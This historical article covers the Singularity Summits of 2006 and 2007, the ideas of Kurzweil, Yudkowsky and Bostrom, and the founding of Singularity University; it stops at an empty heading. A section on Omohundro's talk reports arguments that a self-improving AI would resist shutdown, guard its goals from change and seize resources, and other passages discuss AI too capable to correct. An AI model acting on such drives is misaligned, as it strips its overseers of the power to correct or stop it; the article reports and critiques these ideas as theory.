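# The Singularity Summits, Singularity University and the Singularity Institute's change of name, 2006 to 2013

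## The Singularity Institute, Ray Kurzweil and two ideas of the singularity before 2006

The Singularity Summit (the Summit) was a public conference on artificial intelligence and the future of technology, held every year from 2006 to 2012. Its speakers included both people who looked forward to the singularity and people who feared it. A small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute), was mainly responsible for the conference. In 2008 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University (the University), an unaccredited organisation that taught entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. The University bought the Summit in December 2012 and took over the "Singularity" name. A month later the Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

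Broadly, the singularity is a predicted time when technology, or an intelligence greater than human intelligence, changes life beyond recognition. The word came from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists later used it for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly remarked that technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term popular in the 1980s and 1990s. His thesis, called the event horizon, was that humans cannot predict what happens after something smarter than they are takes over invention.

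Later writers used "singularity" for several independent claims, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's founder, eventually sorted into three schools. Two of these were the most prominent before 2006. Kurzweil argued for accelerating change, and the Institute built its programme on the intelligence explosion.

### Accelerating change

Kurzweil had become known for machines that recognised text and speech and for music synthesisers. He began to study technological trends in the 1970s because he had noticed that most inventions fail by arriving at the wrong time, and he wanted to time his own. He developed this work into a general theory, arguing in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) that information technology improves exponentially, multiplying at a steady rate, but that nearly everyone forecasts as if it improved by the same amount each year.

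He illustrates the difference with a story about a lake where the number of lily pads doubles every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. While he is away the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

In a second example from the book, Kurzweil writes that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and they doubted a plan to finish it in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the job would take 10,000 years. If each year's output is instead double the last, the total is 1 ten-thousandth after the first year, 3 after the second, 7 after the third and 2ⁿ − 1 after n years. After ten years it is 1,023, about a tenth of the genome. After thirteen it is 8,191, and the work ends during the fourteenth. The real project did not double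 so neatly, but with this kind of growth, a sceptic who saw only a tenth of the genome done after ten years could badly overestimate the time needed for the rest.

Kurzweil's measurements show the power of information technology doubling about once a year, which comes to roughly a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. He doesn't claim to foresee which company or product will win. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he compares the problem to predicting the behaviour of a gas, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole quite reliably.

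The common objection is that exponential growth never lasts. A rabbit population stops growing when it runs out of grass, and most growth curves that start steeply flatten into an S. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to each particular technology. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, transistors replaced them. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such technology in a row and expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. His forecast therefore depends on a successor appearing every time. Five cases are some evidence that one will, but too few to establish a law of nature.

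Kurzweil used the curves to predict dates. He put the computing power needed to match the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach it around 2010 and that much power to cost a thousand dollars by 2020. He expected good software models of the brain in the mid-2020s. By 2029, he predicted, a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a human judge could not tell its conversation from a person's. He set the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He still gave a date of around 2045 nearly twenty years later, in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

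He expected humans to merge with machines on that date. Microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would link human neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's mind has a fixed capacity, while the capacity of the machine part would double every year, so the machine part would become dominant in the 2030s. Kurzweil did not regard this as the replacement of humanity. Much of his confidence about artificial intelligence depends on his claim that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological."

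### What Kurzweil wrote about danger

Kurzweil gave a long chapter to risk. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read the manuscript of an earlier Kurzweil book, was alarmed by its forecasts, and wrote the magazine article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", one of the best-known warnings of the period. The two then debated in public, with Kurzweil cast as the optimist, but Kurzweil recalls that he often spent most of his time on stage defending Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible.

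The chapter discusses existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kurzweil considers the nearest to be an engineered virus that spreads easily, incubates slowly and kills nearly everyone it infects. The next is self-replicating nanorobots. He estimates that a runaway nanorobot would need about 10³⁹ copies of itself to consume all living matter. That would take only 130 doublings, or three and a half hours at a hundred seconds each, but he adds that the robots travel slowly and would probably need weeks to spread around the globe.

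Kurzweil argues against giving up the technologies for several reasons. Sick and poor people would go without cures and wealth that were within reach. The miniaturisation of other technologies leads to nanotechnology, so there is no single project to cancel, and only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce a ban on the whole field. Even such a ban would probably fail, because the work would go underground. The least responsible people would then hold most of the expertise, and the scientists who might have built defences would lack the tools.

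Kurzweil did favour narrower limits, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a rule against building devices able to replicate in the wild, with exceptions for a defensive "immune system" and for space probes. He agreed with Joy that nobody should post the genomes of dangerous pathogens online, and accepted that short, targeted moratoriums might sometimes be necessary. He also told Congress that the country should spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences.

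Kurzweil had much less to offer on artificial intelligence. He wrote that there will be "no absolute protection" against AI stronger than the human mind, since a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. His plan was to let AI develop step by step in an open market and to foster tolerance and liberty in society, so that machines developed within it would take on its values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he added. The plan depends on humans merging with AI. An AI that is an extension of its users could take on their values, but it is hard to see how the market would give values to an AI built as a separate thing.

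### The intelligence explosion

The other idea is older. In a 1965 paper that Kurzweil quotes, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, making the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make."

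This argument concerns what happens once a certain ability exists, whether in 2029 or 2300. It does not depend on a chart of past progress, and it yields no date. The growth also differs from steady doubling, in which each step takes as long as the one before. In an explosion the steps get shorter because the designer improves along with the design. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which stays below two years however many redesigns there are. Physical limits would eventually halt a real machine, but perhaps not before it was well beyond human understanding.

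Kurzweil accepted the logic but thought the process would be slower. He argued that a machine at the level of an average person would set off nothing at first, because a hundred people from a shopping mall, given the plans of the human mind and asked to improve it, would not get very far. A hundred trained scientists and engineers might, and a million of them thinking much faster than humans certainly would, but machines would need time to progress from the ability of the shoppers to that of the million. His forecasts therefore left a gap between 2029 and the mid-2040s, a period of "consolidation" in which machines would gain skills and people would merge with them.

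This disagreement about timing matters because people need time to correct mistakes. Over fifteen years, they can watch AI systems fail, repair them and adjust their laws. If the change takes only weeks, the goals that the first such system happens to have may permanently determine the outcome.

### How the Institute changed its aim

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Institute in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At the time, he wanted the singularity to come sooner and expected a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, to be benevolent. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that intelligence brings benevolence, and his main question changed from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a safe one.

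Yudkowsky called the safe kind Friendly AI, meaning a self-improving AI built so that its goals stay good for humanity. He reasoned that a machine that rewrites itself would judge each change by the goals it already had, so it would have no reason to replace bad goals with good ones as it got smarter. By the time its makers noticed a mistake, it might be too capable for them to switch off or correct, so its goals had to be right before the self-improvement started. Kurzweil quotes him as saying that the builders must "get it right the first time" and that the initial design must contain "zero nonrecoverable errors." Kurzweil thought such proposals useful for discussion, but in 2005 he saw no way to guarantee that an AI would hold human values. Both men, then, believed that nobody could contain a superintelligence once it existed. Yudkowsky therefore treated the design of its goals as a research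 problem to solve in advance, and solving it became the Institute's purpose.

A small quarrel in April 2006 showed that the Institute's website had not kept up with its thinking. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, announced the first Summit and praised the Institute's director, Tyler Emerson, for turning one man's venture into a professional organisation with Peter Thiel as an adviser and patron. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal, invested early in Facebook, and was known for spotting what would come next in technology. Emerson wrote in to say that Yudkowsky's work in particular had impressed him.

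In the comments, a reader named Kip Werking complained that the Institute's people seemed far too sure of a happy outcome. Michael Anissimov, who wrote as one of their circle, was baffled: "Everyone is horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster." Werking asked why, in that case, they were working so hard to bring it about. Emerson called this absurd and replied that the Institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and would build it only if the research showed that it was.

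Werking quoted the Institute's website, where a page on why the singularity was worth doing gave the mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits." He found no "if" anywhere. The same sentence also mentions closing a "window of vulnerability", the time in which humanity's technology grows but its intelligence does not, so even the early case for haste was partly about safety. But Werking had read the page correctly, as Emerson conceded. Emerson replied that some of the content was "four or five years out of date" and that the staff hoped to revise it after the Summit. He suggested that Werking read "Friendly AI" wherever the page had "singularity". He was not confident that the outcome would be good, and the rest of his tangled sentence suggests that he leaned towards thinking it would be bad. He called this "an honest answer" and added, "I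 dislike this answer."

Emerson, the Institute's director, spoke for it in a comment thread a month before the first Summit. By his account, the old text dated from 2001 or 2002, soon after Yudkowsky's change of mind. He also explained that the Institute was going before the public because it needed money, contacts, awareness and legitimacy before it could hire gifted researchers for the problem.

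In 2006 the Institute still meant to build a superintelligence, but now on the condition that it first knew how to make one safe. Werking recognized this and was not satisfied. If the event was likely to be dreadful, he asked, why not try to delay it, "even for a day"? Emerson had already argued that someone would solve the engineering problem sooner or later, so humanity would have to face the danger anyway. Werking accepted that premise but denied that it gave him a reason to act, because one person's effort would count for as little as one vote in a presidential election. Emerson thanked him for the discussion but did not answer the question about delay.

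## The first two Singularity Summits, 2006 and 2007

### Stanford, 13 May 2006

The first Summit was a free one-day meeting in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium on Saturday 13 May 2006. The formal host was the Symbolic Systems Program, a Stanford degree programme on human and machine intelligence. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list a month beforehand in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists six co-sponsors: the Institute, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE and the student group Stanford Transhumanist Association. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

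*Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), an event listing, put the hall's capacity at around 1,800. Kurzweil's publicist wrote, in a post that appears in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, that every seat was full and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007), a newspaper preview of the second Summit, put attendance at the first at 1,300. The publicist may have counted reservations rather than attendees, since people who book a free seat often don't turn up.

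The organisers gave nine of the speakers a question each. They asked Kurzweil whether the singularity would be a gradual "soft" takeoff or a rapid "hard" one, and how humans would stay in control. They asked Yudkowsky how people could shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was asked how likely a network of "superminds" was to eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Christine Peterson, who had co-founded a nanotechnology institute, was asked how to bring people and the biosphere through safely. The futurist Max More was asked whether human emotional and ethical intelligence would keep up with growing cognitive powers, and the novelist Cory Doctorow was asked whether technology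 would serve people or control them.

Only two of the nine questions were purely technical. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had to consider whether molecular manufacturing would speed up its own development. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had just won a desert race for driverless cars, had to compare AI with human skills. The other seven concerned danger, control or wisdom, so the programme included the worriers' concerns from the beginning.

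Kurzweil spoke first and gave a follow-up at the end of the day. The bloggers whom Fight Aging! quoted wrote mainly about the benefits he forecast. He predicted that people would take on different bodies at will, and that nanotechnology would make nearly any product cheaply and eventually make death a solvable problem. By the late 2020s, artificial blood cells would let a swimmer sit at the bottom of a pool for an hour. He also predicted that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year.

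The organisers had asked Bostrom whether superintelligence would reduce existential risks, and he listed it among the possible causes. In the transcript, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he sorts risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person, and how probable they are. A car theft harms one person, who recovers, while a thinner ozone layer harms everyone, but in a way people can live with. Existential risks rank highest in both scope and severity because they also affect all later generations.

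He divided such disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and his examples included nanotechnological weapons and a badly programmed superintelligence. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops further. In a "shriek", it develops, but only into a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because a flawed superintelligence is in charge. In a "whimper", a flourishing civilisation slowly evolves away from everything it once valued. Bostrom said an AI disaster was easier to picture with a rapid takeoff but could also result from a softer one. If he was right, the slow transition that Kurzweil expected would not by itself make people safe.

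Bostrom could offer only rough estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie had put it at 30 per cent over five centuries, the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 per cent over one, and Bostrom himself had once written 25 per cent. He said that all of these were more or less arbitrary, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But he argued that even a 1 per cent chance deserved far more attention than it was getting. To explain the neglect, he cited an experiment on what people would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Bostrom suspected that people are just as insensitive to the difference between a large disaster and the end of humanity. He called for research, including research on Friendly AI, and admitted that nobody yet knew which measures would reduce the danger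 and which would increase it.

According to *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a blogger's summary, Yudkowsky's talk was about an AI with access to its own source code, which could produce one improved version of itself after another. In a newspaper preview that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he had said the result could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very bad otherwise. He and Bostrom thought the outcome depended on work that people had to do in advance. Kurzweil also saw dangers, but expected people to deal with them along the way, as they merged with their machines.

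Hofstadter spoke second and doubted the quality of the whole discussion. *Is the singularity near?*, a blog post by a member of the audience, says his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous treatment. He did not dismiss the idea, though. He said that it seemed wild but raised profound questions, and that scientists would be "hugely irresponsible" not to try to work out what was coming. Emerson (2007) included this passage from his talk in the Institute's announcement of the next Summit, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Hofstadter later changed his mind about how far away AI was. In an interview reposted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled that the goal of making rigid machines behave fluidly had once seemed "infinitely far away."

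The environmental writer Bill McKibben appeared from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that the technology would go wrong, but McKibben was the only one of these speakers who thought that people should not want it even if it worked. According to a live blog quoted by Fight Aging!, he said that people should aim to live instead of to live forever, and that they had more than fifty years before but were less happy. The blogger, who favoured life extension, called this a platitude and replied that people could pursue both aims.

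The audience seems to have liked the critics. Another of the bloggers in the Fight Aging! roundup reported, with some dismay, that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views". Dick Lepre, who wrote about economics and described the day on Daily Kos, was stunned by how many speakers and listeners feared a disaster. Both men were enthusiasts who called any kind of doubt "reactionary", but they had the same complaint, so the crowd was probably not simply Kurzweil's following.

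The programme included no advocate of government regulation of intelligent machines. Bill Hibbard, who wrote on AI safety, complained about this three days before the meeting in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006). He thought that McKibben wanted a total ban, and that Yudkowsky had only contempt for regulation and hoped the Institute would build the first AI before governments could react. He asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes spoke at the 2007 summit.

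### Who founded the Summit

The sources credit different people for the Summit. In April 2006 Emerson told readers of Fight Aging! that it was a Stanford event, not the Institute's. Doctorow, one of the speakers, wrote on the blog Boing Boing (2007) that he had appeared at "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit". Kurzweil's publicist credited Emerson, working with Kurzweil. In an August 2007 press release, Emerson explained why "I have created the summit." The version that lasted is in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a web page from 2013 or later, which names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a news report on the 2012 Summit, had already named the same three. *Ray Kurzweil*, in the magazine h+, credits the Institute only with sponsoring the first meeting.

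The papers from 2006 are the best evidence for the formal arrangement, in which Stanford was the host and the Institute was one of six sponsors. The publicist is a good witness to who did the work, because she was there and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Emerson's part at the expense of her own client. Kurzweil contributed the keynote, his website's sponsorship and the book that had made the subject popular. Thiel was a moderator, and his fund was a sponsor. MIRI's list is therefore fair as a list of contributors, but it leaves out Stanford and does not name Emerson.

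Emerson made the two statements sixteen months apart, and his situation had changed in between. In 2006 the Institute wanted legitimacy, and having a university's name on the event helped. By the summer of 2007 Stanford was no longer involved, and Emerson was selling tickets for a conference the Institute organised alone.

### San Francisco, 8 and 9 September 2007

The second Summit, titled "AI and the Future of Humanity", ran for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts Theatre. A ticket cost $50 and covered two lunches and a reception. Emerson wrote that such a conference would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that the Institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience. His announcement listed seventeen speakers, not including Kurzweil.

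Counts of that audience vary widely. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine *Reason*, put it at about 600. Abate's figure of more than 700 was a forecast, published the day before the summit opened. Steve Omohundro, one of the speakers, reported about 1,000 people and more than forty media outlets in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) said only "hundreds". The theatre had 962 seats, so Omohundro's figure would mean a full house. Some people came for only one of the days, so the total over the weekend could well have been higher than the number Bailey saw at one time. Even the highest figure is below the lowest for Stanford, where entry was free.

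Thiel opened the meeting by predicting that the twenty-first century would be far greater than the twentieth, far more terrible, or both, according to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). The speakers who followed disagreed about nearly everything, including when human-level AI would arrive. Peter Voss, who ran a small AI company, said it would almost certainly take less than ten years and quite likely less than five. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the singularity a period rather than an event. According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), Brooks thought an AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to build a Boeing 747 by accident in the back yard. Brooks also warned against picturing advanced AI in an otherwise unchanged world. He said that the Parisians who watched the first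 hot-air balloons could not have foreseen aircraft noise, and that by the time such an AI arrived, people would have changed too, many of them with brain implants.

They also disagreed about how to keep an AI well behaved. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine ethics, argued against fixed rules because an AI that could edit its own code might delete them, and he asked his listeners to imagine applying the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron fraud. He wanted AIs to have something like a conscience and their source code to be open to inspection. Yudkowsky asked what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built AIs with Greek values, which would presumably have vetoed a civilisation that abolished slavery and gave women rights. Hughes argued for the position that Hibbard had found missing at Stanford. In the abstract of his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007),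 he judged machine minds greater than human ones very likely within fifty years and called for steps to stop them from threatening everyone else. Bailey heard him suggest treating dangerous AI like nuclear weapons, which only governments may own. Bailey objected that governments can be dangerous too, and that somebody would build AI in secret anyway. He concluded that readers should hope the Institute built it first.

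### Yudkowsky's three schools

The speakers also used "singularity" in different senses, as they had in 2006. The printed programme at Stanford that year defined it as an event horizon beyond which models of the future stop working, while Kurzweil, in the press release for the same meeting, described a period of very rapid change. On the first morning in San Francisco, Yudkowsky tried to sort the meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He set out the same scheme in an essay that the Institute, now called MIRI, published on its blog that month (MIRI, 2007).

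| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, but people expect only as much change as they have already seen | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can know what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
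| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence, before it reaches any physical limit | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky explained the last of the strong claims by comparison with nuclear fission. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off on average. If the number is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and the series dies out after about ten improvements in total. If the number is 1.1, the hundredth round alone brings nearly 14,000. A small difference in how well a system can improve itself therefore determines whether its progress stalls or grows explosively.

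The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, the tools for improving intelligence will come sooner than most people expect. If those tools create a feedback loop, there is reason to expect a future that differs in kind. But the claims are independent, because progress could be steady for a century and still end in a machine that redesigns itself.

Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims conflict, using the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. This forecast contradicts the event horizon claim because it requires knowing what minds beyond our own will achieve. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress should outpace Moore's law once the designers themselves run at the speed of transistors.

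Some arithmetic shows how large the second contradiction is. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's date, and computing power then doubles every year, it will have doubled seventy times by 2099, an increase of about 10²¹. If the machines do the designing, and the first doubling takes a year but each later one takes half as long as the one before, they will finish the same seventy doublings before 2031, unless physical limits stop them. The two theories agree until 2029, but their dates for the seventieth doubling are 68 years apart.

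So Yudkowsky was right about this pair of claims, but only for forecasts that go beyond the first smarter-than-human mind. Predicting when that mind will arrive doesn't conflict with either of the other schools, but Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 goes further. He could reply that engineers have for decades used computers to design better computers, so his curves already include the feedback. That is partly true, but the engineers' brains ran at the same speed throughout, and nobody has data on what happens when that changes.

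The conflict with the event horizon is also real, mostly because of the word "absolutely". Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate that a person would have to play as well as the machine to know where it would move. Yet a weak player who could not guess any of its moves could still predict that it would win. Vinge did not consistently hold the strong version. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he asked whether people could guide events to survive, a question with little point if nothing after the threshold is foreseeable.

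The event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict in the same way, though Yudkowsky's example does not cover this pair. The claim that a self-improving mind will race towards the limits of physics is a prediction about what such a mind will do. Friendly AI needs even more foresight, because its builders must know that the system will keep its goals through every redesign. Yudkowsky therefore could not have accepted the strong event horizon and continued his own work.

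He complained in the essay that people kept mashing the three ideas into "Singularity paste". Much of the audience still did this. Corwin concluded that most people there used the word for any AI that clearly surpassed humans. She found the intelligence explosion the most compelling of the schools and accelerating change mostly absurd, because a trend is much easier to see in hindsight than in advance. Another visitor wrote in *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) that there seemed to be no agreement on what the Singularity was, when it would happen or whether it would be good or bad.

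### Omohundro's four drives

On the second day Omohundro, founder of the company Self-Aware Systems and an adviser to the Institute, attempted the kind of prediction that the strong event horizon rules out. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that a system becomes easier to predict if it keeps rewriting itself, because all such systems converge on one design.

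That design is the rational agent of economics textbooks, which goes back to von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The agent has a utility function, which scores every possible future by how much the agent wants it, and a separate set of probabilities that express its beliefs. For each action, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Humans often don't behave like this, and Omohundro thought the theory would describe AIs much better than it describes people.

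Omohundro had to explain why an AI built in some different way, say from a neural network, would end up as such an agent. He started from the fact that everything a system does uses up space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do work. He called any flaw that makes a system waste these resources a vulnerability. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles forever, wasting petrol. Inconsistent beliefs about probability are also a vulnerability, because a bookmaker can offer a person who holds them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

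Animals have flaws of this kind because evolution only removes the ones that cause trouble in practice. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving system, however, can search itself for flaws that no situation has yet exposed and repair them. A mathematical theorem shows that a system with no vulnerabilities of this sort must behave as a rational economic agent.

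From there Omohundro derived four drives. Having more resources, or using them better, helps with almost any goal, whether that goal is money, world peace or winning at chess.

The first drive is efficiency. The agent will divide its resources among its parts until an extra unit would add the same value in any of them. Omohundro's example was the human body, in which the heart should take space from the lungs as long as the gain from a larger heart exceeds the loss from smaller lungs. By the same rule, an AI should give plenty of memory to a lesson about tigers that may save its life and none to something that will never happen again.

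Self-preservation comes next. Suppose a chess program's utility is the number of games it wins. It expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts, so its expected total is 900. Any way of preventing the shutdown that loses it fewer than 100 wins is worth taking, although no programmer mentioned survival. The agent will also guard its utility function, for example by locking copies away, because a future version with different goals would do things that score very badly under its present goals.

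The third drive is acquisition, which Omohundro considered the source of most of the frightening scenarios. Nearly all matter and energy is in space, so a chess machine that plans far enough ahead will try to acquire a spaceship. The fourth, creativity, is the search for new ways to raise utility. He found it the most human of the drives and thought it might produce music, love and poetry. He feared that an agent with only the first three would look to people like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath".

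Omohundro argued that a designer could write goals that oppose the drives, such as a cap on resources, but that obeying them would put the agent at a disadvantage and leave it with a constant incentive to do otherwise. He concluded that the choice of utility function was the critical issue, and compared it to a wish made to a genie, who grants what people ask for rather than what they want. He hoped that people who were not technologists would help choose it.

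The first step of the argument is the weakest, because a real system has to spend resources to find its own inconsistencies and may reasonably leave many of them alone once the search uses more than it saves. The theorem also concerns only whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not what they are. An agent can consistently prefer a future in which it shuts down on request to any other. The drives follow for goals that benefit from survival and more resources, and Omohundro assumed, plausibly but without proof, that most goals do. Yudkowsky had already argued that a self-improving AI would keep whatever goals it started with. Omohundro's talk gave people worried about AI a further argument, that even a harmless-looking goal could bring an AI into competition with people.

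### Norvig's doubts and Kurzweil's reply

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had opened the same day with doubts about accelerating change. Bailey reports that Norvig showed world economic output growing at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and average life expectancy rising without speeding up. Such economic growth is still exponential, doubling output about every 44 years, but the rate was not increasing and the curve showed no sign of an approaching break.

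Norvig had also looked for such a break in AI research. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blogger's report of the talk, he searched the academic literature since 1968 for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous". Researchers had announced breakthroughs in much the same way throughout that period, so he saw no evidence that a great discovery was near. The test was amusing but weak, because it measures how researchers advertise their work rather than how much the work achieves.

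Norvig listed what general AI would need: a logic that handles probabilities, layered representations (from pixels to lines to faces to people in a crowd), and efficient, continuous learning from large amounts of data. He did not say it was impossible, but Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reported that Norvig did not expect it to appear overnight and thought people would recognise it only in hindsight. In a much later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*, he again rejected a hard takeoff and predicted that AI would get better and people would "just get used to it".

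One of Norvig's examples supported Kurzweil's case. In a 1986 novel, Arthur C. Clarke imagined an archive 1,500 years in the future that held a few billion pages and answered one user at a time, in tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second. Even Clarke, a bold forecaster, had greatly underestimated how fast information technology would improve.

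Kurzweil replied that his forecasts of acceleration were mainly about information technology. He also argued that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new iMac cost $1,149. Adding up what buyers spent would show a decline, even though the iMac was a vastly better machine.

Bailey thought the point about quality was excellent, and it is a good criticism of output figures, but it does not apply to life expectancy, which is counted in years. The first reply is also a large concession, because Kurzweil's singularity is a transformation of human life and so requires the acceleration to spread from computers to medicine and the rest of the economy. Norvig's curves suggested that by 2007 it had not. Kurzweil believed it would spread once biology became an information technology.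 He had tested that belief with his forecast at Stanford that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year, but by 2021 it was not.

Kurzweil took part by video, so he was not in the theatre to argue with Norvig in person. The Institute announced his participation only on 6 September, two days before the Summit began, as KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil to participate in Singularity Summit via videoconference* (2007) records. His session was a forty-minute dialogue on the Sunday afternoon. By Bailey's account, he gave essentially the same dates for AI as in his book. His role was less central than at Stanford, where he had been the keynote speaker and had spoken both first and last.

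## The founding and early teaching of Singularity University, 2008 to 2012

### A book, a dinner and an older school

Peter Diamandis had degrees in medicine and molecular biology but had made his career in private space flight. In his twenties he helped found the International Space University, and his X PRIZE Foundation later paid $10 million to the builders of a private, reusable manned spacecraft. He read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* while trekking in Chile, and it inspired him to start Singularity University, according to *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012), a report reprinted in the Mail & Guardian by a Guardian journalist who took one of the University's courses. The University's *Who founded Singularity?* adds that he pitched the idea over dinner. Unreasonable Group's *Singularity University*, a short profile, dates the proposal to April 2007, between the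 first Summit and the second. None of these accounts mentions the Institute.

The International Space University, which started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1987, brought together people from many countries and disciplines to study space. Diamandis and Kurzweil wanted a similar mix of people at Singularity University, but to study a different subject. Their co-founders included Robert Richards, who had co-founded the International Space University, and Michael Simpson, its president. Salim Ismail, a former Yahoo manager who became Singularity University's executive director, said the connection gave them "a living model" to build on.

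The founders' conference took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. A few dozen guests heard Diamandis, Kurzweil, the Google co-founder Larry Page, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and Pete Worden, who ran the centre. The organisers asked everyone to keep the plans confidential until a public announcement. An IBM researcher who spoke at the conference described the day on his blog, but the post soon disappeared.

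The announcement came on 3 February 2009 at TED, an invitation-only conference in California on technology, entertainment and design. The University's press release, published by SpaceRef as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), named Worden among the founders and Google as the first corporate sponsor. Pae's Los Angeles Times report, *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, also named Worden, along with Diamandis and Kurzweil, as one of the people behind the school.

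NASA (2009) called Worden a founder in its release, then added a clarification. It stated that Worden had hosted the conference and that he and other Ames staff had offered suggestions, but that no NASA employee had any further part in running the University or any financial interest in it. Employees could still lecture there or enrol as students. NASA's only stated reason for the clarification was to remove confusion, but Worden's centre was leasing the University its premises, so a founder's role could easily have looked like a conflict of interest.

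### What the University taught and sold

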